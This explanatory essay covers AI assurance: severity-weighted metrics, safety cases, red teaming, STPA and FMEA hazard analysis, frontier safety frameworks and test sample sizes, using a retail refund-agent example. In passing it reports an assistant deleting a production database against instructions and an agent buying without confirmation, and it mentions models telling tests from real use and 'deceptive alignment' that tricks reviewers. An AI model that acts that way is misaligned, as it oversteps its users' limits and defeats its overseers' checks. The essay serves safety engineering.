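# Assuring AI systems through continuous evaluation, red teaming, audits, incident analysis and safety cases

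## What assurance is and where its methods come from

Assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the word also covers the work that produces this confidence. For AI systems, this work consists of testing, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, monitoring in daily use, investigation of what goes wrong, checks by outsiders, and a written argument that combines the findings. Engineers, soldiers, pilots and accountants developed most of these methods for other purposes, often decades ago, and AI developers began using them seriously only in the 2020s.

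The common alternative to assurance is to run an AI system on a set of tasks and report the share it gets right. This score makes systems easy to compare and gives engineers a clear target. But because it is an average, it doesn't show which failures occurred, how bad they were, whom they affected, or whether the result still holds after an update.

### What a score of 99% leaves out

Suppose an online shop is choosing between two AI agents (programs that take actions to carry out tasks, rather than only answering questions) to handle refunds. It tests each on 10,000 jobs, and each fails on 100, so both score 99%. The first agent's failures are all late refunds, which cost £5 each in staff time, or £500 in total. The second agent's failures are 95 late refunds and 5 jobs in which it deletes part of the order database, which costs £20,000 each time to restore. Its failures cost £100,475 in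 total, about 200 times as much as the first agent's.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a real deletion of this kind, in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The paper also cites an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Weighting failures by severity helps less than one might expect. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as one minus the probability that an agent breaks a constraint multiplied by the average severity of the breach. A breach of low severity counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If every failure in the shop counts as a breach, with late refunds as low and deletions as high, the first agent scores 1 − 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.9975 and the second scores 1 − 0.01 × 0.2875 = 0.9971. The second agent's failures cost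 two hundred times as much, but the scores differ only in the fourth decimal place because the worst category weighs only four times as much as the mildest. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard limit, since averaging would hide an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1%.

The average also doesn't show which customers the failures affect. If 500 of the 10,000 customers write in Polish and all 100 failures fall on them, the failure rate is 20% for those customers and zero for everyone else. The average can also stay the same when an update changes which jobs fail. If a new version of the agent fixes 60 of the old failures but fails on 60 jobs that used to work, the score is still 99%, and anyone who retests only the old failures will report an improvement.

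It also matters whether an agent fails on the same jobs every time. If it does, the shop can send those jobs to a clerk. To measure this consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and compute (2*p* − 1)². A task scores 1 if all its runs end the same way and 0 if half of them succeed, and the agent's score is the average over the tasks. An agent that always fails on the same 1% of jobs scores 1. If it instead has a 1% chance of failing on any job, it scores 0.98², or about 0.96, and the shop has no way to know which refund to check. The team applied its twelve measures to 15 models on two benchmarks and found that overall reliability had barely improved over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy had risen.

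*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) raises a further objection, that tests of an agent on isolated tasks confuse the agent's accuracy with the reliability of the whole arrangement of people and software around it. On this view, the shop should measure how much safer its refunds become once clerks work with the agent, including how often they follow its advice when it is wrong. This is harder to measure, and it is why the definition of assurance includes the words "for a stated use".

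### The terms, and how the methods fit together

Suppose the shop builds its agent on a *frontier model*, a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The shop is the agent's *developer*, the organisation that builds the AI system and must show that it is safe enough. The firm that trained the model is the model's developer and must show that the model is safe enough.

A *hazard* is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in the setting where people use it. The agent's power to delete orders is a hazard in the live shop but not in a test copy. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The *failure rate* is the share of uses, hours or miles in which a defined failure occurs. The *threshold* is the level of risk or failure, fixed in advance, above which the shop may not use the agent as planned. A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers risk,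 such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users type, or limiting what the agent may do.

*Continuous evaluation* means repeatedly testing and measuring a system throughout its life, on a schedule and whenever something relevant changes, such as when the supplier replaces the model. A *red team* is a group of people or programs that try to make a system fail so that its owner can learn how it fails. Once customers arrive, the shop keeps a *performance log*, a record of what they asked, what the agent did and what happened next. The shop can use the log to compute *safety indicators*, which are quantities measured in use, each with a preset limit, that show whether a claim about safety still holds. One indicator might be the number of disputed refunds per thousand.

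An *incident* is an event in which the system caused harm or broke a safety limit. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm, for example when the agent drafts a refund of £20,000 instead of £200 and a clerk happens to notice.

An *audit* is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone not responsible for it. In an *embedded assessment*, outside evaluators get access like that of employees, usually on the developer's premises. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case or the step from the evidence to that claim. If the shop's safety case relies on clerks checking large refunds, but they skip the check on busy days, that is a defeater.

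These methods build on each other's results. The shop uses its list of hazards to decide what to test. If the agent can delete orders, for example, somebody has to try to make it do so. Tests and red-team attacks provide the first evidence of how often the agent fails and under what pressure. The shop then uses logs and incidents to correct that evidence and add hazards to the list, as real customers behave in ways that no tester thought of. Auditors check that the tests measured the right thing and that the shop's practice matches its paperwork. The safety case links each claim to its evidence, so when a result changes, the shop can see which claims it has to reconsider.

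### Safety cases and the operator's duty to argue

Britain's nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. A 1957 fire in a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a dedicated inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. Under the Act of that year, every nuclear plant needs a licence before it operates. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) explains that a standard condition of the licence requires the licensee to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. Britain's current nuclear regulator, ONR, also requires licensees to review their cases periodically.

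Most other British safety law was prescriptive, meaning that it spelled out the measures to take. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, gave an example in his lecture *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996). In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later new legislation required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. Such a rule suits a danger with one known remedy. But Cullen argued that major accidents often come from several factors coinciding and are unlikely to recur in exactly the same way. He granted that specific rules are easier to understand and enforce, but they go out of date, cannot cover every contingency, and may weaken the sense of responsibility of the people who run the plant.

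When a committee under Lord Robens reviewed workplace safety law in 1972, Britain had 30 Acts and 500 sets of regulations on the subject. The committee recommended that regulations should, where practicable, set goals and let employers work out how to meet them, on the principle that those who create a risk have the primary responsibility for controlling it. Two years later, a chemical plant in Flixborough exploded after a badly designed modification, killing 28 people. After another chemical disaster, at Seveso in Italy, rules introduced in 1984 required British manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to document their major hazards and show that they had adequate controls. Offshore oil remained outside this development until 1988.

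On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea set off a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Government inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies, and the operator, Occidental, had already been successfully prosecuted. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented Cullen's report on the disaster to Parliament in 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weaknesses in management control. He found that senior managers had been too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained, and that the government's inspection regime had not put enough emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety. Inspectors who look for faulty equipment may find it without noticing that the company fails to learn from the faults.

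Cullen made 106 recommendations, centred on the safety case, and the government accepted them. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. After a transitional period ended on 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation in British waters unless the regulator had accepted its safety case. The operator had to show that its management system and audit arrangements were adequate, that it had identified all major hazards, and that it had reduced the risks to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". The legal meaning of that phrase goes back to a 1949 judgment. An operator must keep reducing a risk until the money, time and trouble of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

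Safety cases shift the burden of proof. An operator subject to prescriptive rules has done its duty if it has followed them, even if the rules missed something. A safety case instead starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is not, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) puts it. The operator still has detailed rules, but it writes them itself and can be prosecuted for departing from them once the regulator has accepted the case. Cullen called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

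Wilkinson describes a 1970s offshore platform whose operator, while preparing its safety case, discovered long stretches of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent some £6 million to fix this. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a review by the regulator, HSE, put the industry's costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 to £1.4 billion and found evidence of a substantial reduction in risk. That evidence calls for some caution because it came from risk figures in a limited number of the operators' own safety cases, not from a count of accidents. Of the 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others credited Cullen's report.

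Prescription does not always fail. Wilkinson notes that detailed rules for power presses, enforced by inspectors, were widely reputed to have cut accidents dramatically. He thinks a safety case regime needs a competent, independent regulator with real legal powers. Without a critical reader, a safety case can become what Haddon-Cave (2017) called "paper safety" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He used the term after a military aircraft that had a safety case exploded in 2006 with 14 people on board.

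### Red teams, confidential reports and audits

Red teaming comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a table-top exercise in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). American planners kept the colours during the Cold War, with red standing for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's first formal uses of "red team" to as early as the 1960s. Red teaming gave someone the job of raising objections that a group in agreement would not raise. Israeli intelligence set up a unit for this purpose after its analysts unanimously dismissed the Arab troop movements that preceded the 1973 war.

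In computing, the practice is somewhat older than Majumdar and colleagues suggest. They credit the US National Security Agency with the first such teams, in the 1980s, but *Multics Security Evaluation*, by two Air Force officers (Karger and Schell, 1974), had already described an attack on Multics, an operating system with unusually strong security for its time. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) thought the individual flaws they had found mattered much less than their demonstration that malicious software, such as a hidden trap door, could subvert the protection mechanism itself.

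AI developers inherited both traditions, though unevenly. Majumdar and colleagues complain that developers still attack finished models but have largely dropped the earlier task of questioning the plan, including whether a problem needs AI at all.

Confidential incident reporting comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Washington. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident some weeks before, but the warning had reached only United's pilots, not TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has run a reporting system for American aviation in which pilots and controllers describe their own errors in confidence. NASA collects the reports because it cannot punish the people who send them. Such reports are also useful outside aviation. In a speech for an anniversary of Piper Alpha, Cullen remarked that signs of danger had frequently preceded the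 major accidents he read about.

Audit comes from finance, where owners needed a check on managers whose books they could not inspect themselves. A British Act of 1844 required joint-stock companies to appoint auditors. Cullen applied the idea to safety in two layers. The operator regularly audits its own safety management, and the regulator reviews that audit.

### What the older industries had

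All of these methods grew up around machines that differ from a frontier model in ways that matter for the evidence.

A reactor protection system has a specified function, so engineers can list what it must do and what would count as failure. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, usually offer their models to a very large number of people for open-ended use, as Buhl and colleagues point out. The "stated use" in the definition of assurance therefore has no obvious limits. Feakins and colleagues add that it remains unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should consider, and who should decide. Frontier AI also lacks the settled industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive safety requirements.

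Designs in the older industries are comparatively stable. Changes to them can be deadly, as at Flixborough, but are typically local, such as a new pipe or a different valve. Retraining an AI model can alter its behaviour on tasks the developer never meant to affect. Even without retraining, better prompts and surrounding software can make the same model more capable than it was when the developer tested it.

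Engineers also know much about how their machines fail. American nuclear regulators model thousands of potential failure modes in reactors, and aviation authorities expect flight-critical software to execute deterministically, so that the same input always gives the same output. Feakins and colleagues observe that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test planes did not crash. They want AI developers to argue for safety in the same way, from choices made before and during training. This demand is fair but hard to meet while nobody can predict in detail what a given training choice will do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that excel at difficult tasks and fail at some simpler ones. It also reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which none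 of the older methods allows for.

AI also lacks an operating record like aviation's. American aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a figure based on decades of counted flights as well as on analysis. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and at ten minutes each a week they would pass a billion hours in about nine weeks. But those hours are spread across all kinds of tasks and many models, which developers keep replacing, and nobody was counting the failures in most of them.

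## Stating what must be shown about a system and its use

Before the shop can test whether its refund agent is "safe", it has to write down which system it means, what people may use it for, what counts as a failure and how often that failure is acceptable. Otherwise the word is so loose that almost any result could fit it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accept a claim about reliability only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence about the exact configuration in use.

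Suppose the shop has grown into a large retailer whose agent grants refunds in 50,000 conversations a day. Its managers most fear that the agent will disclose one customer's data to another. They decide to withdraw the agent if this happens in more than 1 in 100,000 conversations, a rate equal to one disclosure every two days, or about 180 a year.

They also need a rule for counting disclosures. They decide that a disclosure is any conversation in which someone receives another customer's name, address, order or payment detail that they did not supply themselves. Three such messages in one conversation count as one disclosure. If the agent looks up the wrong customer's address but never passes it on, that is a near miss. Pan and colleagues would also count unacceptable steps as failures, such as an unauthorised look-up on the way to a correct refund.

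### Where the system ends

The retailer must answer for more than the language model. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, though no single part seems to have failed.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) recommends drawing the system boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. Engineers at a nuclear plant, for example, can control whether radioactive material escapes, but not the wind. By this rule, the retailer's system includes the model, its instructions (the prompt), the tools for looking up orders and paying refunds, the filter on outgoing messages, and the clerks who take over difficult conversations. A customer who shares a password with a flatmate is outside the system.

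Leaving out the clerks would change the result a great deal. Suppose the agent hands them 2,000 conversations a day, mostly awkward cases that involve two accounts, and the clerks disclose something in 1 of every 5,000. That makes 0.4 disclosures a day, when the threshold allows 0.5 for the whole system. This leaves 0.1 a day for the agent, which would have to keep its disclosures below about 1 in 500,000 conversations.

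The permitted use needs limits too. The retailer allows the agent only to handle refunds of up to £100 in its British web chat, in English and Polish. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recommends narrow agents of this kind because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that may do anything. The people at risk include every customer in the order database, most of whom will never talk to the agent.

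Finally, the claim has to specify a version of the system. Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and to retest whatever it affects. That is difficult when another company runs the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers may update their models without notice, so the retailer may not know that it is running a different system from the one it tested. It can ask the supplier for a fixed version, with notice before any change. If the supplier refuses, the retailer can rerun a standard set of conversations every day and look for shifts, though this will catch only changes that show up in those conversations.

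The supplier cannot make the retailer's claim. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety work, which examines what a general-purpose model can do apart from any particular use, from "downstream" work on a system with a defined purpose. A supplier may have excellent evidence that its model will not help anyone build a weapon, but that evidence does not show whose address the retailer's order tool will return.

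### From a faulty part to its effect

The retailer now has to find out how a disclosure could happen. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start by dividing the system into components. They write down what each component is for, list the ways it could fail, and trace each failure up to its effect on the whole system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which analysts then score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 125.

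The function of the order lookup tool is to fetch the order the agent requests, and one way it can fail is to return somebody else's. The cause might be a software fault that swaps two replies when requests arrive at the same moment. The agent then reads out a stranger's name and address. The retailer's analysts score this failure 5 for severity, 2 for probability and 4 for detectability, where 5 means hardest to detect, giving a product of 40. As a safeguard, they attach a unique code to each request and discard any reply with the wrong code. This lowers probability and detectability to 1 each and the product to 5.

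(The scale that Sulaman and colleagues print runs the other way, with 5 for the causes that controls detect most easily. Multiplied as they describe, it would move well-guarded failures up the list.)

Multiplying the ratings can mislead even when the scale runs in the right direction. Deletion of the order database might score 5 × 1 × 2 = 10 and late refunds 2 × 4 × 2 = 16, which would put late refunds first. A sensible team reads every line with a severity of 5, whatever its total score.

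FMEA considers one cause at a time, so it tends to miss combinations of causes. It also requires someone to list the ways each part could fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example where the "part" is the training meant to align a model with its developer's aims, and the failure is "deceptive alignment", where the training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. It rates the probability of this failure as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as "extremely low". An analyst can turn those words into scores, but the scores would be guesses.

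### From an unsafe command to its cause

A system can fail even when every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of rental cars that nobody could drive off a ferry in Washington state. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, and the ferry had moved the cars. Leveson and Thomas look for such failures using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of control: who or what gives commands, on what information, and with what effect.

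The analyst first identifies a loss, here the loss of a customer's privacy, and then the hazard that could lead to it: "one customer's personal data appears in another person's conversation". Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard should define what unsafe means. They also advise against naming a component, because this narrows the search too early. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the system must keep each customer's data out of other people's conversations.

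Next, the analysts draw the control structure. Managers set refund rules for the agent and the clerks, the agent sends commands to its tools and messages to customers, and logs flow back up. For each command the analysts check four possibilities:

- Somebody fails to give it when it is needed.
- Somebody gives it when it does harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

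One result for the retailer is "The agent sends order details when the person in the chat has not shown that the order is theirs." The context, which begins at "when", matters most because sending order details is usually what the agent is for.

The analysts look for causes only at this stage. Suppose a customer logs in, discusses her own order, and adds that her sister's parcel was damaged too. She types the sister's order number, and the agent reads out the delivery address, which the sister had kept from her. The login check worked, the tool fetched the order requested, and the filter, which looks for card numbers, found none. The designers had never decided whether a login covers a second order. An FMEA team would probably have missed this, because the tool returned the right order. The request codes that fixed the earlier fault would not help either. The retailer needs a tool that blocks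 access to any order outside the logged-in account, whatever the agent requests.

Doshi and colleagues work through a similar case, a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent reveals it to the user's colleagues in an email about a rescheduled meeting, without any attacker being involved. The team uses an adapted STPA to derive requirements and turns them into rules for software outside the AI model to enforce, such as a ban on emails containing data private to the recipient's colleague. In a simplified formal model, a checking program found leaks only when the rules were absent, within the limited sequences of steps it explored. The team had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

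STPA has gaps too. It is a worst-case method, so the retailer cannot use it to estimate whether the sister's case will occur once a week or once a decade. It also depends on how the analysts draw the control structure. If they forget that clerks can paste text into a chat, they will not examine that action.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes found by older methods, and more. Sulaman and colleagues got a result less favorable to STPA when they compared it with FMEA, an older method, on a car's collision-avoidance system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. They counted 13 as common to both, which leaves 8 that only FMEA found and 9 that only STPA found. This is one system, and the counts are approximate because some STPA hazards were broad enough to match two from FMEA. Still, a retailer that used only one method could miss hazards the other would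 have found. Neither method found any human errors, perhaps because the car system involves little human input, but that explanation would not apply to the retailer, which has clerks.

Developers have only recently begun to apply STPA to frontier models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards must always match the model's actual capabilities. If they fall behind, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict what the model may do. The requirement is clear, but someone still has to work out how to measure the mismatch.

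Language models can do some of the repetitive work in hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at going through a checklist of unsafe commands, with people reviewing the output. But a tool that drafts the analysis can introduce its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found hazards that included unlogged model calls and reports released with unresolved validation errors.

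### The hazard log

The results go into a hazard log, a running record of each hazard, its possible causes, the safeguards against it, the limit that applies and the person responsible. Three lines of the retailer's log might look like this:

| Hazard | Possible causes | Safeguards | Limit | Owner and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1: A customer receives another customer's data | Tool swaps two replies; customer asks about a relative's order | Request codes; tool opens only the logged-in account | 1 in 100,000 conversations | Data protection lead. Open: account rule untested |
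| H-2: The agent pays a refund that nobody is owed | Customer invents damage; agent pays again after a timeout | £100 cap; one payment per order | 0.2% of the money refunded | Payments lead. Open: cap works, repeat payments untested |
| H-3: The agent promises a refund that the rules exclude | Agent reads an old policy page | Agent sees only the current policy | 1 in 2,000 conversations | Customer service lead. Controlled: review at next policy change |

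The third line has a precedent in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues cite. In that case, an airline chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

The log is useful only if people keep updating it. The retailer adds lines after tests, complaints and incidents, and keeps old lines even when a hazard seems to have gone. If it removes the refund tool, it closes H-2 and records why, so that anyone who later restores the tool will see the warning. If every line has been marked "controlled" since launch, usually nobody is reading the log.

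### Choosing the threshold

One way to arrive at the figure of 1 in 100,000 is to set an absolute rate based on how many disclosures the retailer and its customers could accept. Everyone then knows in advance what would count as failure, and an outsider can check whether the system has failed. But because the rate is per conversation, the number of disclosures allowed grows with the business. If the number of conversations doubles, the retailer can disclose the data of 360 people a year and still meet its threshold. A fixed threshold also gives the retailer no reason to improve the system once it has passed.

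The British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable supplies that reason. Suppose each disclosure costs £2,000 in compensation and staff time, and the agent is exactly at the threshold, with about 180 disclosures a year. A better filter would cost £60,000 a year and prevent half of them, saving £180,000, so the retailer must buy it. Paying people to read every message before it goes out could prevent the other 90, but at one minute per conversation and £15 an hour, it would cost about £4.6 million a year, some 25 times the £180,000 it would save. Most people would call that grossly disproportionate, but the phrase specifies no ratio. The answer also depends heavily on the £2,000 figure, which is far too low when a woman's violent former husband learns her address.

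The retailer could instead require the agent to be no worse than its clerks. If old transcripts show that clerks disclosed data in 1 of 50,000 conversations, an agent at 1 in 100,000 would halve the rate, and refusing to use it would leave customers worse off. This argument is strong where the old way of working is known to be tolerable, but often nobody has checked. Lee and colleagues note that developers compare many AI systems with human or automated systems that never went through formal certification. An average can also hide clusters of errors. Clerks make mistakes one at a time, but a faulty update could make the agent repeat the same disclosure in hundreds of conversations within a few hours.

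The retailer can combine the three. It sets a fixed limit at half the clerks' rate, then keeps buying safeguards even after the agent meets that limit, as long as they are reasonably cheap. Showing that the agent meets the limit will take hundreds of thousands of test conversations.

### When the failure is rare and catastrophic

None of this works well for disasters. Suppose a developer decides that its model may cause, on average, no more than one death per thousand years through accidents that kill a thousand people at once. Such an accident could then happen, on average, no more than once in a million years. Nobody can observe a rate that low, so the developer would have to calculate it from assumptions that may be wrong. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two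 weeks in 2013.

Sometimes it is best not to rely on a rate. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists strategies that need no probabilities, such as building in more strength than seems necessary, making systems fail safely, and dividing them into compartments so that damage cannot spread. The retailer doesn't have to estimate how often its agent would delete the order database if it can remove the agent's permission to delete anything.

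A frontier developer cannot remove dangerous knowledge from its model so neatly. Many developers have therefore published safety frameworks, company policies that set thresholds for what a model can do. For example, if a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, stronger safeguards must be in place. These frameworks rely on capabilities that can be tested instead of a probability of harm that nobody can measure, but the developer must also argue that the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

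In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall, 16% for identifying risks and 17% for analysing and evaluating them. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. Most frameworks covered two to four known kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and usually did not explain why they left out others. None included a commitment to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed.

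The thresholds were weaker still. No developer stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear how likely such harm could be before it would stop. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift counted as meaningful. No developer set a measurable limit for safeguards, such as a maximum share of attacks that could succeed.

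Some frameworks also measured risk against what competitors do. Anthropic reserved the option of lowering its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, arguing that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Both points have some force for a single company, but if every company reasons this way, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them. The retailer's clerks at least provide a baseline that doesn't change with what competitors do.

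These scores measure documents, and a developer may do more or less than its document promises. A developer can also score well with a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write one of the frameworks they scored, that of the Emirati company G42. Anthropic has since replaced the framework they scored with a February 2026 version that drops its commitment to pause unilaterally, and it published its reasons at length.

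### Claims that no result can contradict

A claim can be too vague to disprove when it is first written, or become so when it is revised. One version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that speed up AI research "substantially", and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version dropped the example and referred only to "historical rates". The retailer would do the same by replacing "1 in 100,000 conversations" with "disclosures are rare". A claim is not ready for testing if the managers cannot say beforehand which result would make them withdraw the agent.

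Changing the threshold after seeing the results does similar damage. Suppose the retailer tests 400,000 conversations and finds six disclosures, or about 1 in 67,000. The agent has missed its threshold but has a lower disclosure rate than the clerks, and somebody suggests that "no worse than the clerks" was the sensible standard all along. That may be true, but if the agent had done worse than the clerks, the same person might have proposed a third standard. The retailer should record its threshold, with the date, before the test. If it later has good reason to change the threshold, it should record the old figure, the result and the reason, and test again on new conversations.

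xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final version without them. Stelling and colleagues report this sequence without claiming to know the motive. An outsider cannot tell whether xAI had found the thresholds badly designed or merely inconvenient.

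The choice of boundary can make a claim just as hard to disprove. Suppose the retailer tests its agent on a copy of the order database that contains a single invented customer. The agent could complete a million conversations without disclosing another customer's data, because the database would contain none.

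## How much a set of test results can show

The retailer will withdraw its refund agent if the agent discloses one customer's data to another in more than 1 in 100,000 conversations. Suppose a team runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no disclosure. An agent that discloses data in 1 of 20,000 conversations, five times the limit, would produce the same result about 61% of the time. The retailer needs a larger test. It can calculate how much larger, but the calculation is useful only if the test conversations resemble the ones customers will have.

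### Sampling from expected use

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The test score then estimates the score on that population, with a calculable error. For the retailer, the population is next year's conversations. Because the retailer can't sample those, it takes a random sample of last year's chats with clerks and has testers or simulated customers replay them against a test database of invented people.

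Making up the questions takes less work, but the results may then depend on how the testers write. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether 17 text models admit to being an AI when asked. The share of honest answers ranged from 8% to 92%. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variance in the answers, and the choice of model only 10–18%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used and can differ considerably from one user to another. They knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. A sample of web chats therefore cannot show how reliable the agent is on a telephone line, or with people who search for a message that makes it fail, so the retailer also needs a red team.

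### The rule of three

Suppose the agent discloses data in a share *p* of conversations, and that each conversation is independent of the others. One conversation is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* conversations in a row are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The retailer wants the highest *p* that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

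After *n* trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the retailer needs 300,000 conversations without a failure, or six days of its normal traffic. If each conversation costs 10p to run and check, the test costs £30,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the test needs about 460,000 conversations.

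The 95% means that an agent whose rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a passing agent is safe also depends on how many of the agents people submit are bad, so it may not be 95%.

Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that makes disclosures at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 conversations without one, and even an agent at a tenth of the permitted rate fails about one time in four. The retailer can reduce the chance of failing a good agent by planning a longer test. With 474,000 conversations it can allow one disclosure, and with 630,000 it can allow two.

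Once failures occur, the retailer needs a confidence interval for the failure rate. The six disclosures in 400,000 conversations from the earlier example give a rate of about 1 in 67,000, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 180,000 to 1 in 31,000. The retailer can't conclude that the agent meets the limit of 1 in 100,000, though it may, or that it discloses less often than the clerks, because both the limit and the clerks' rate of 1 in 50,000 lie inside the interval.

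For frequent failures, Miller gives the usual standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. With 100 failed refunds in 10,000 jobs, the interval is 0.8% to 1.2%. With no failures, the interval is zero plus or minus zero, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain never to fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test sets with known true scores. At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and find the so-called "exact" interval too wide, though for a safety limit an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

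### Subgroups and severity

An overall bound can hide a bad result for a small group. If 5% of the 300,000 conversations are in Polish, a clean result in those 15,000 shows only that the Polish rate is below 1 in 5,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same practice in drug safety, where analysts apply the rule of three to side effects that no trial participant had, including within age and gender groups. The retailer can test a larger share of Polish conversations than its traffic contains, as long as it weights them down when calculating the overall rate.

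Checking more groups makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong. Each 95% bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time, so with 20 groups the retailer should expect up to one wrong bound on average. To keep the chance of any error below 5%, it can require 99.75% confidence for each group. The 3 then becomes a 6, so every group needs twice as many conversations.

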